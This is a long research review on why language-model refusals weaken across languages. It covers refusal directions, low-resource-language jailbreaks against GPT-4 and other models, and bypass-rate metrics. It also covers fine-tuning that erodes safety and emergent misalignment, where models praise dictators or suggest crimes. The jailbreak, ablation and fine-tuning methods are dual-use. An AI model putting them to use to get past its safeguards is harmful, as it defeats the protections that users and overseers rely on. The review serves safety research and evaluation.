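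The directions measured in Bashkir and Tajik did much less. Ivanova concludes that neither reliably affected refusal in any language, including its own. This is about right for Bashkir. Removing the Bashkir direction barely affected refusal in English and had a modest effect in Belarusian. In Bashkir, it made the model refuse more often, whereas removing a refusal direction should make it refuse less. For Tajik, the conclusion is too strong. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, which is 63% of the possible increase, and in English from 4.9% to 33.2%.

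The correction also exaggerates moderate changes when there is little room for an increase. The fall of 15.7 points in Bashkir, for example, becomes a Δ of −1.30.

A refusal direction may be hard to measure in a language in which the model rarely refuses. The choice of layer may also have contributed. Bashkir's direction was most similar to the English one at a later layer than the one Ivanova used for the tests, and Tajik's was most similar at an earlier layer.

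The baseline rates also need some caution. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, without being a native speaker of any of the three languages, and was least confident about Bashkir. The model might answer a garbled request because it missed the meaning. The compliance rate also counts every reply that is not a refusal, even a useless one. In Belarusian, the compliance rate was almost 25%, while a separate measure of successful attacks gave 16%.

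### How much of the English signal remains

In Ivanova's experiments, the researcher moved the model's state along the English direction. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026) instead measures how far harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili move it without help. For each language, the researchers subtracted the average state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, as in English. They then calculated

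retained share = (r_language · r_English) / (r_English · r_English),

where the dot means multiplying two rows of numbers position by position and adding up the results. The share is 100% if harmful requests move the state as far along the English direction as they do in English, zero if they don't move it along that direction at all, and negative if they move it the other way.

For Swahili in a Llama model, the calculation was 4.73 / 17.32, or 27%, the highest of 12 results from three models and four languages. The other 11 were below 10%, and six were negative. Native speakers had corrected the translations, so bad translation is a less likely explanation here than for Bashkir.

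These low shares are compatible with a common mechanism. A direction can control refusal in a language even if requests in that language hardly move the model's internal state along it, much as the English direction did in Bashkir. The African study included no interventions, so it cannot confirm this for its four languages. It also used small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and measured the percentages at a single middle layer. The models split Amharic words into many fragments, which may distort the measurement for that language.

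Lack of understanding does not explain every failure. In one case, the model Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

### Does the model recognise the harm?

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that the models they tested usually detected the harm in a request even when they failed to refuse it. The three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili and Amharic. The researchers used the ten high-resource languages together to measure one direction in the model's internal state, then scored every request by how far the state lay along that direction.

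In the low-resource languages, harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful requests in the high-resource languages. That drop could be enough to prevent a refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score is above 5, and that harmful and harmless requests score about 8 and 2 in English but about 4 and 1 in Amharic. The model would answer the harmful Amharic requests because they score below 5, even though they still score higher than the harmless ones.

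If this is the problem, a threshold suited to each language should help. Aziz and colleagues set each language's threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, and strengthened the direction only for requests above it. In the low-resource languages, the average gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

The remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma 2, the threshold had missed 94% of the harmful requests that the model still answered. In Qwen2.5, the threshold had correctly flagged 68% of such requests, but the model answered them even with the direction strengthened.

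How well a model seems to recognise harm also depends on the harmless requests used for comparison. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a classifier on a model's internal states for English requests and applied it to nine other languages. They measured how often it would score a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The classifier scored 0.98 in Amharic and 0.99 in Swahili against ordinary harmless requests, but only 0.56 and 0.79 against harmless requests that sound dangerous, while French stayed at 0.99. (The paper once describes both groups of requests in the harder test as safe, apparently by mistake.) Much of what looks like recognition of harm in low-resource languages may therefore be recognition of topic or style.

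Translation quality does not fully account for the drop. Telugu and Vietnamese requests survived translation back into English about equally well, but the score fell by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.02 in Vietnamese.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) also used closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, in 18 languages. Its results suggest that both kinds of failure occur, but in different languages. In Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, classifiers could still detect harm from the models' internal states, even under conditions where the models often complied. In Yoruba and Zulu, detection fell almost to chance in the later layers. A lower threshold might therefore help in Hindi, but it can do little in Yoruba or Zulu, where those layers barely distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

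### From recognising harm to writing a refusal

Researchers usually measure the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it may capture the recognition of harm more than the refusal itself. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, measured the two separately in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. They got a harm direction by comparing harmful and harmless requests, and a refusal direction by comparing the model's refusals with its compliant answers.

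In the middle of the network, the harm direction was almost the same in every language the researchers tested. Its cosine similarity was 0.90 between English and the five Indian languages, and 0.95 among the Indian languages. It was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, with a similarity of at most 0.10, but it still influenced refusal. When the researchers strengthened the harm direction throughout the model's answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones.

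The languages diverge in the later layers, where the model produces the refusal. Most of Sarvam's layers contain 128 small sub-networks called experts, and each token uses six of them. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts most associated with harmful requests in each language. In the middle of the network, each Indian language shared five to seven of these with English. In the last layer, it shared two at most. The same pattern appeared in an unrelated model, Qwen3-30B. This suggests that languages share the mechanism for recognizing harm but not all of the mechanism that turns this recognition into a refusal. The researchers suggest that this difference may be why refusals fail in one language and not another, but they have not shown that it causes the failures.

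### More than one direction

Refusal may also involve several directions within a single language. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime, saying that a task is beyond the model's abilities and asking for missing information. Each kind had its own direction. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

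Yet strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused. With the safety direction removed, the model still refused 30% to 50% of the requests that it would normally decline for reasons other than safety. A direction can therefore work as a general control for refusal without being the whole mechanism.

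The additional directions may not carry over to other languages. Ifebi and colleagues looked for five directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in English. Only the first also separated them in most other languages, and it hardly worked in the languages with the least data. The other four either barely worked outside English or helped only with particular groups of languages. English refusals may draw on several signals where refusals in other languages draw on one, but the researchers inferred this from recorded internal states and did not test it by changing those states.

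## Why are refusals weaker in some languages?

In 2023 GPT-4 refused 99% of a set of harmful requests in English but only 17% of the same requests in Zulu. Models seem to use much of the same mechanism to refuse in different languages, and harmful requests in low-resource languages often fail to trigger it. That could be because safety training left those languages out, because the test requests were badly translated, or because the model misunderstood them. Some requests may also mean something different in another culture. Each explanation accounts for part of the evidence, but none accounts well for a 2026 result in which more than a third of the commercial model versions in one large test were least safe in English.

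### GPT-4 in Zulu and Hmong

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests, both in the original English and translated by machine into 12 other languages. They counted an answer as unclear if it neither helped nor refused, such as nonsense or a mere translation of the request. The table gives some of their results as percentages.

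| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Italian | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| Ukrainian | 2.3 | 96.0 | 1.7 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |

The study is best known for a higher figure, 79%, which counts a request as answered if GPT-4 answered it in any of the last four languages. The average for those four was 35%. If every request GPT-4 answered in the other three languages had also been answered in Zulu, the combined figure would have been 53%, the rate for Zulu alone. If its failures to refuse had been independent across the four languages, the combined figure would have been about 84%. The actual figure is close to 84%, so GPT-4 answered rather different requests in each language.

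Yong and colleagues explain the gap as *mismatched generalization*, a term they take from Wei and colleagues (2023). Pretraining covers more languages than safety training does, so in some languages the model can help with a harmful request but has not learned to refuse it.

On this account, the most dangerous languages are the ones a model is moderately good at. GPT-4 was good at Italian, and its refusals carried over. It was good enough at Zulu to give harmful answers, many of which were coherent when translated back into English. In Hmong it almost never refused, but two-thirds of its answers were useless. A model that got better at Hmong without more safety training could therefore become more dangerous in it, with results closer to those for Zulu.

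### How much of the gap is left?

That version of GPT-4 is more than three years old, and recent studies disagree about what has changed since. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to none of 75 requests in English, but to 35 of 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The paper compares this with the 79% from 2023 and infers that a smaller gap remains. The comparison is weak, because the models and requests differ and the older figure combines four languages. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested commercial models and concludes that translation alone is no longer an effective way to get past their safeguards.

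Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, found a much larger gap in October 2026. The study covered ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. To avoid blaming translation for answers that were already unsafe in English, it used a conditional measure:

bypass rate = (requests safe in English but unsafe in translation) / (requests safe in English).

Suppose a model handles 80 of 100 requests safely in English but gives unsafe answers to 24 of those 80 when they are translated. The bypass rate excludes the other 20 requests, so it is 24 / 80 = 30%. The average rates in the study ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

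This measure only counts changes for the worse. A model that gave unsafe answers to 10% of requests in every language, but to a different 10% each time, would have a bypass rate of about 10% even though it was as safe in translation as in English. In one earlier study, 18% to 28% of requests got a refusal on some runs and an answer on others. Some of the 21.9% to 44.4% is therefore probably ordinary inconsistency, which asking again in English would also reveal.

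The ten models tended to be weak in the same language families. This might reflect how models learn, but it might also reflect the translations, which were garbled more often in some families than in others. Migone could not separate the two explanations. The ranking of the families also varied somewhat from model to model, and this variation remained after every control in the study. Garbled text alone explains this variation poorly, since all the models were tested in the same languages.

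Migone also could not determine which model was safest. Three ways of calculating bypass rates, each meant to estimate the same quantity, gave nine of the ten models different ranks from the same answers. The choice of denominator can change the ranking. If the rate includes only requests that a model handled safely in English, a model that handled only the easiest ones safely is judged in translation on those alone, while a more careful model also has to keep refusing the hard ones. The denominator similarly affects how languages rank in GPT-4's 2023 results. Zulu had the highest share of harmful answers overall, but if we exclude unclear answers, GPT-4 answered 76% of the remaining requests in Zulu and 86% in Hmong.

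Welo Data (2026) names Migone as its vice-president of research and innovation. The company, a division of the translation firm Welocalize, sells multilingual testing to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in how large the problem appears. Its *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) had already described a study with the same numbers of models and languages and more than 210,000 answers. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If the rate in the Indo-European languages were 30%, it would be roughly 41% to 45% in the other two families. Word order made no meaningful difference.

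The earlier account also shows why the size of the gap between languages can mislead. The models whose safety dropped most in translation, by 20 to 25 percentage points, were strong on safety in English, while those that dropped by less than six points gave unsafe answers at a high rate in every language.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

A high compliance rate in Swahili could mean that the model is generally weak at refusing, that the requests are hard to refuse, that Swahili is difficult for all models, or that a few requests go wrong specifically in Swahili. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate these explanations with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers.

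The team used 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages. They tested 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at several levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers. On a sample of 300, two human graders agreed with its safe-or-unsafe ratings 93% and 97% of the time.

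For configuration j, request i and language L, the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ · [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)]),

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The other symbols stand for these quantities:

- θⱼ is the configuration's general robustness, and δⱼL is how much more or less robust it is in language L.
- βᵢ is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
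- γL is the extra difficulty of language L for every model and request.
- τᵢL is the prompt-specific gap, the extra difficulty of this one request in this one language.
- αᵢ is how sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose an invented model has θ = 2 and a request has β = 0.5 and α = 2. In English the sum is 2 × (2 − 0.5) = 3, and σ(3) gives a 95% chance of a safe answer. In Swahili the model might be slightly less robust (δ = −0.2) and the language slightly harder (γ = 0.3). The sum is then 2 × (1.8 − 0.8) = 2, and the chance falls to 88%. If this request also has a gap of τ = 1.5 in Swahili, the sum is 2 × (1.8 − 2.3) = −1, and the chance is only 27%. Nearly all of the drop from 95% to 27% comes from τ, which is specific to this request in Swahili, so more Swahili training in general might not be the right repair.

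The data alone cannot determine all of these values, because adding 1 to a language's difficulty and subtracting 1 from every gap in that language leaves every prediction the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests whose difficulty changed least between languages, kept their gaps close to zero, and assumed that most other gaps were small too. In simulations resembling the real data, 3% to 27% of the requests chosen this way did change difficulty across languages.

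The choice of English as the reference language also affects which gaps rank as the largest. When the team repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the reference, two lists of the 100 largest gaps typically shared about 55 entries. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, but I would not put much weight on the gap for any single request.

### Least safe in English

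The model's robustness in a language can rise or fall, and for many configurations it rose outside English. Compliance rates here cover all ten languages.

| Family | Configurations | Compliance rate (%) | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5 | 2.3 to 4.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9 to 3.0 | 4 |
| GPT | 12 | 4.2 to 6.6 | 0 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5 to 11.8 | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3 to 28.1 | 16 |

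Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, and the count stayed between 19 and 22 whichever language served as the reference. The Grok models answered 22.0% of harmful requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues read 300 pairs of answers from configurations that were least safe in English, and typically found detailed help in English and a short refusal in the other language.

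On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but the list had changed, with eight GPT configurations added and eight fewer Grok ones. Being least safe in English therefore recurs across datasets, but it doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of a model.

Other studies have also found that the safest language differs between models. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found English to be the safest language for open models but one of the least safe for Anthropic's Sonnet. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a Llama model was most vulnerable in English, while Olmo, another open model, had a compliance rate of 0% in English and 13.7% in translation.

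Nobody has identified the mechanism behind this. A model with weak safety training might give the most harmful help in the language it handles best. That would fit Grok's high rates but not DeepSeek's, which were among the lowest.

### Predicting refusals in a new language

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well their equation predicted results they had left out. They scored it by how often it ranked a random safe result above a random unsafe one, so a score of 0.5 is again no better than chance.

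With a random fifth of the results held out, the full equation scored 0.940. Without the prompt-specific gaps it scored 0.888, and using the average rate for each request in each language scored 0.896. With a whole language held out, the equation scored 0.875, while predictions based on rates for that language were no better than chance. The equation has no estimate of difficulty for a held-out language, so its accuracy there comes from how robust the model is and how hard the request is in other languages.

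The equation did less well with new models. When a whole model family was held out, it scored 0.834, below the 0.863 scored by the simple table of past rates.

The gaps were most common in the languages with the least data. In Javanese, 44% of requests had a gap larger than the language's general difficulty would explain, and in Swahili 34% did, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Large gaps were more common for requests about theft and weapons than for requests about discrimination. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more between repeated tries, so testing each request only once is more likely to miss a failure in those languages.

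### Too little safety training

Most people first attribute weaker refusals to a lack of safety data, and languages other than English do have less of it. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), a review of nearly 300 papers, found that even Mandarin gets only about a tenth as much safety research as English.

But low-resource languages are short of pretraining text as well, and the effects of the two shortages are hard to separate. *The Language Barrier* (2024) translated a safety dataset and trained a model on it in different languages. Training improved safety less in the lower-resource languages, and the paper traced the weakness to pretraining. GPT-4 gave a relevant answer to only 80% of requests in low-resource languages, compared with almost all in high-resource ones. However, safety training in all 12 languages brought Krasnodębska and colleagues' 70B model below 1%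 in its smaller languages, which it already handled well. Safety examples probably close the gap only once a model is competent in the language.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes that a proper test would need both a breakdown of the training data by language and models that differ only in how much pretraining or safety training each language got. Developers of commercial models rarely publish such a breakdown.

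The weakness may lie in the model itself or in the separate filters that many commercial services run on requests and answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, it is unclear whether the model, the filters or both fail outside English. If a filter works only in English, more safety training for the model would not fix it.

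The English reversal is the strongest evidence against a simple version of this explanation, in which only the amount of safety data matters. English almost certainly has the most safety data, yet 22 configurations did worst in it.

### Bad translations

Most multilingual safety tests use requests translated from English, so a failure may come from the translation rather than the model. Early evidence suggested that using machine instead of human translation made little difference. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the requests that Zhang and colleagues later used, found that 11.15% of answers were unsafe with machine translation and 10.19% with human translation.

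Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result with more data. The correlation between translation quality and the prompt-specific gap was about −0.10, so quality explained about 1% of the variation in the gaps. When native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated the translations, the correlation was even closer to zero.

The few very bad translations mattered more. Requests whose translations native speakers rated as poor had an average gap of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. Six of the 50 requests with the largest gaps were severely mistranslated, when about two would be expected by chance. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", which gives a model no reason to refuse.

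A correlation can also be near zero because opposite effects cancel out. A mistranslation may remove what makes a request look criminal, so the model answers it, or it may make the request incomprehensible, so the model gives no useful answer and looks safe. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* gives evidence of the second effect. Jailbreak success rates rose by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu when human translators replaced machine translation, so bad translation had been making weak safeguards look stronger.

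The 1% figure also comes from only nine translated languages, most of which have plenty of text, and from a dataset that native speakers were supposed to have translated. Machine translation into smaller languages is less reliable. In a strict audit for *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), 91.2% of Swahili translations kept both the meaning and the harmful intent, but only 74.0% of Igbo translations did. Bad translations may well matter more in a study of 78 low-resource languages than they did here.

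### Refusing, or not understanding?

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request looks safer than it is. Poor comprehension therefore cannot explain why models give more harmful answers in Zulu, but it can hide how weak their refusals are in languages they know even less well.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, with human labels for comprehension as well as harm. It concluded that where comprehension was low, models appeared safe mostly because they failed to engage with the request. In Yoruba, poor comprehension limited the models' answers more than any safety policy did.

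*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models in English and five Indian languages. In Hindi, the models refused 43.8% of requests and gave harmful answers to 6.1%, so about half of their responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers. One model, when asked in Kannada for help with a fraud, replied with facts about the Kannada language and the region's silk and sandalwood.

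In Shukla and colleagues' results, the models refused 39.3% of requests in English and gave harmful answers to 4.7%. The other 56% received answers that were neither refusals nor harmful, a larger share than in Hindi and the same as in Gujarati. This contradicts the paper's claim that such answers are much rarer in English, which it uses to argue that they are a sign of safety breaking down across languages. These answers must have causes besides the language, perhaps requests that did not call for a refusal.

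Zhang and colleagues tested whether Grok looked safer outside English because it failed to understand the language. Only 2.2% of its answers showed such a failure. Correcting for them changed compliance rates by less than a percentage point, and compliance in English remained six to nine points higher than in every low-resource language. They used a small model to judge the answers and audited only Grok. Still, the result is plausible for a large commercial model in languages such as Bengali and Swahili, and it does not conflict with the findings in Yoruba. How much incomprehension distorts a test depends on the model and the language, so each test has to measure it.

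Refusals are not always weaker outside English. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of the time across nine arrangements of languages within a prompt.

### Requests that mean something else

Even a perfect translation can change how a request comes across. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to review 30 faultless translations that had some of the largest gaps. The speakers saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some requests mentioned US-specific things such as the FBI or Social Security numbers. Five of the 12 had also changed in tone, for example by sounding less threatening than in English.

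The researchers call this a plausible contributing factor, which seems right. But thirty cases is a small sample, and the 12 would be more informative if compared with the same count for translations with ordinary gaps.

Adapting requests to local conditions doesn't seem to have a consistent effect on refusals, which suggests that cultural mismatch isn't a major cause of the weaker refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* compares plain translations of requests with localised versions in eight languages. Localising raised the share of unsafe answers from the open model Apertus 8B in all eight, but lowered it in most languages for the other three models.

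The same experiments suggest that details smaller than cultural differences, such as the wording of a request, can determine whether a model gives an unsafe answer. The requests were templates with blanks to fill in. Templates that led to unsafe answers with some fillings but not others accounted for 60% to 100% of all unsafe answers, and testing only one filling per template missed about half of the templates that could lead to one. Some apparent differences between languages may therefore come from wording.

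### Does ability generalise further than alignment?

Mismatched generalization is a small example of a larger, disputed problem with advanced AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalise further than alignment, which means having the goals the developers intended. A system with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions wherever chemistry matters, and because such errors get corrected, many kinds of training lead towards the same general competence. Mistaken goals are not corrected in this way, and a system can behave well throughout training for reasons that stop applying later. Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and the intelligence it produced also works for building rockets. But people did not come to want as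 many descendants as possible, and many use contraception.

Beren Millidge argued the opposite in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). Judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about. Reward models, which score outputs during training, can be fairly small and learn from little data. A model can also pick up human values early, because they appear throughout the text it learns from, but it may lack the knowledge and practice it needs to act competently in a new domain.

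GPT-4's answers in Zulu fit Soares's argument. The model could help with more than half of the harmful requests and refused only 17% of them, so its ability had carried over to Zulu better than its refusals had. The 70B model whose refusals carried over poorly from English to Slovenian is a similar case.

Much of the refusal behavior did carry over between languages, which lends some support to Millidge's view. GPT-4 refused at least 95% of the harmful requests in Ukrainian, Mandarin and Italian, and in the RefusEU experiments English training alone produced most of the safety gain in the other languages. The 22 configurations that were safer outside English also count against the expectation that alignment always lags behind. Aziz and colleagues found that models often detect harm in requests they fail to refuse, which fits the idea that judging is the easier part, though detecting harm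 doesn't make a model safer if it still answers.

Jailbreak studies are also a biased sample for comparing how well ability and refusal carry over between languages, because they count the cases in which ability carried over and refusal did not. In the reverse case, a model may answer a harmless question in Hmong poorly, which lowers its score on some other test. A fair comparison would measure how far ability and refusal each fall in the same languages. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* comes closest, reporting a correlation of −0.70 between a model's general accuracy in a language and its rate of unsafe answers there. Ability and safety therefore tend to decline together, but a correlation cannot show which declines faster.

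Soares was also writing about the goals of systems much more capable than GPT-4. A model can fail to refuse in Zulu without having any goal that its developers would object to, because refusal may be little more than a learned response to some inputs and not others. For the same reason, refusing in every language does not show that a model's goals are good.

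## Can training in one language or task change behaviour elsewhere?

A model can reliably refuse harmful requests in every language its developer tests, then comply with some of them after a customer fine-tunes it on harmless data. Fine-tuning changes parameters that the model also uses for other languages and tasks, so it can spread damage as well as abilities. Researchers have measured such side effects between languages, and between tasks as different as writing code and giving life advice. They disagree about whether the effects have a common cause inside the model.

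### What one training step changes

Suppose that one layer of a network multiplies each incoming vector by a grid of parameters. A training example reaches the layer as the vector *a*, and the error would fall if the layer's output moved in the direction *d*. A small training step adjusts the grid to move the output that way. For any other incoming vector *b*, the output then changes by

ε · (a · b) · d,

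where ε is the size of the step and the dot, as before, means the sum of the position-by-position products.

If *a* is (1, 0), an input with the vector (0.8, 0.6) gets 80% of the training example's change, and an input with (0, 1) gets none. An input with (−0.6, 0.8) changes in the opposite direction, which is one way interference can arise.

According to the formula, if a question has nearly the same vector in English and Korean, training on the English version changes the output for the Korean one almost as much. The same holds for a harmless request and a harmful one with similar vectors, because the formula doesn't depend on what the developer wanted. This is only a rough guide, since real networks have dozens of layers that change together, but it shows how similar vectors can lead to both useful transfer and unwanted side effects.

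### Harmless examples in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues measured these side effects in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026, ICML). They had a model generate 1,000 English questions and answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages, from Chinese to Irish. They then fine-tuned six small open models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on one language at a time. Including the originals, repeated runs and variations, they had 357 models.

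The researchers gave each model 440 harmful requests in English and in the language it was fine-tuned in. Native speakers had checked the translations. The table gives compliance rates, in percent, for the smallest model of each family.

| Model | Fine-tuned in | English requests, before | English requests, after | Requests in fine-tuning language, before | Requests in fine-tuning language, after |
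|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 | 65.5 | same | same |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 | 38.4 | same | same |
| | Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
| | Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 | 69.8 | same | same |
| | Portuguese | 83.2 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
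| | Hindi | 83.2 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

Fine-tuning on the same harmless content more than doubled Gemma's compliance with harmful requests in English but lowered Qwen's. Qwen's apparent improvement may be a sign of damage, because it also became less willing to answer harmless requests. Fine-tuning Llama in Hindi made it less safe in English and safer in Hindi, though with gentler fine-tuning its compliance with harmful requests in Hindi rose slightly instead.

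The larger Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, best illustrates the problem with testing only in English. Fine-tuning it in English hardly changed how often it complied with harmful English requests, and fine-tuning it in other languages generally made it comply less often. But after fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. A developer who tested only in English would have concluded that the model had become safer. These results support Hawkins and colleagues' statement that English-only checks provide "inadequate assurance".

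Changes in general ability were not a reliable warning sign either, since scores on a short knowledge test rose in some models and fell in others as compliance increased. Most models started with lower compliance in languages other than English, so part of the rise in those languages may have occurred because fine-tuning made the models better at answering any request. The study covers mainly small models, which changed more than the larger ones. Native speakers also judged 17% of the sampled Irish training translations inaccurate.

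### Korean answers without Korean training

Hawkins and colleagues translated the answers back into English and had another model grade them. Fine-tuning also changes a model's style, which a grader might misclassify as harm. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) checked this with human readers in *Lost in Refusal*. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic classifier then flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests as unsafe or controversial, up from 5.2%, but the share flagged in English did not clearly change.

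The rate was still about 18% when the team left Korean out of the training altogether, so bad Korean training data does not explain the rise. Nor does simply disturbing the parameters, since the researchers detected no rise when they changed them by the same amount in random directions. Both results are consistent with the training having altered something the languages share, but they do not explain why Korean suffered more than English.

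Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the training runs without knowing which model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points, compared with the classifier's 14.1. A fourth reader, one of the paper's authors, found no rise. The classifier also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless prompts. The damage is therefore probably real but smaller than the classifier's figure, and similar exaggeration could affect other studies that rely on automatic grading.

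Nikkumbh and colleagues restored much of the lost safety by adding a few dozen of the original model's refusals, repeated several times, to the training data. This also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples in one language also weakens its refusals in others. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) report this in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* and attribute it to safety-related information that the languages share.

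### From flawed code to bad life advice

Side effects can also spread between tasks. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions that weren't about code. The researchers used the term emergent misalignment for bad behaviour in unrelated contexts that results from fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

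*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers in Betley and colleagues' work was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 fixed in advance. It also reports that most of the effect disappeared when they presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course, so the models seem to have learned something from the code's apparent purpose.

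Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that flawed code was only one of many possible causes of broad misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set produced broad misalignment. For example, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not produce broad misalignment.

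Something already in the model must have made broad misbehaviour easy to learn. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the wearing away of safety training does not explain it. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer and was never trained on bad examples written by another model.

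### A toxic persona

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into features like those in Anthropic's study of opposites. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active each became after bad fine-tuning, then tested the top 1,000 by strengthening them one at a time. They named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

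Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice, a judge model scored 17% to 35% of answers as coherent but badly misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved Gemma model produced a rate of 62%, while random features from the same pool had almost no effect. The features that produced misalignment varied in the behaviour they caused. In one model, one feature led to megalomaniac declarations and another to strict rules about gender roles, which looks more like several bad characters than one.

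Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Either the question-and-answer form or the model-written phrasing made the difference. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, got broad misalignment from human-written answers to chemistry questions on a public forum, which suggests that the form mattered. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones.

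They also found that fine-tuning shifted a model's vectors for its training prompts and for unrelated test prompts in similar directions. The shifts were more similar where the vectors had overlapped before fine-tuning, as the formula for a single layer predicts.

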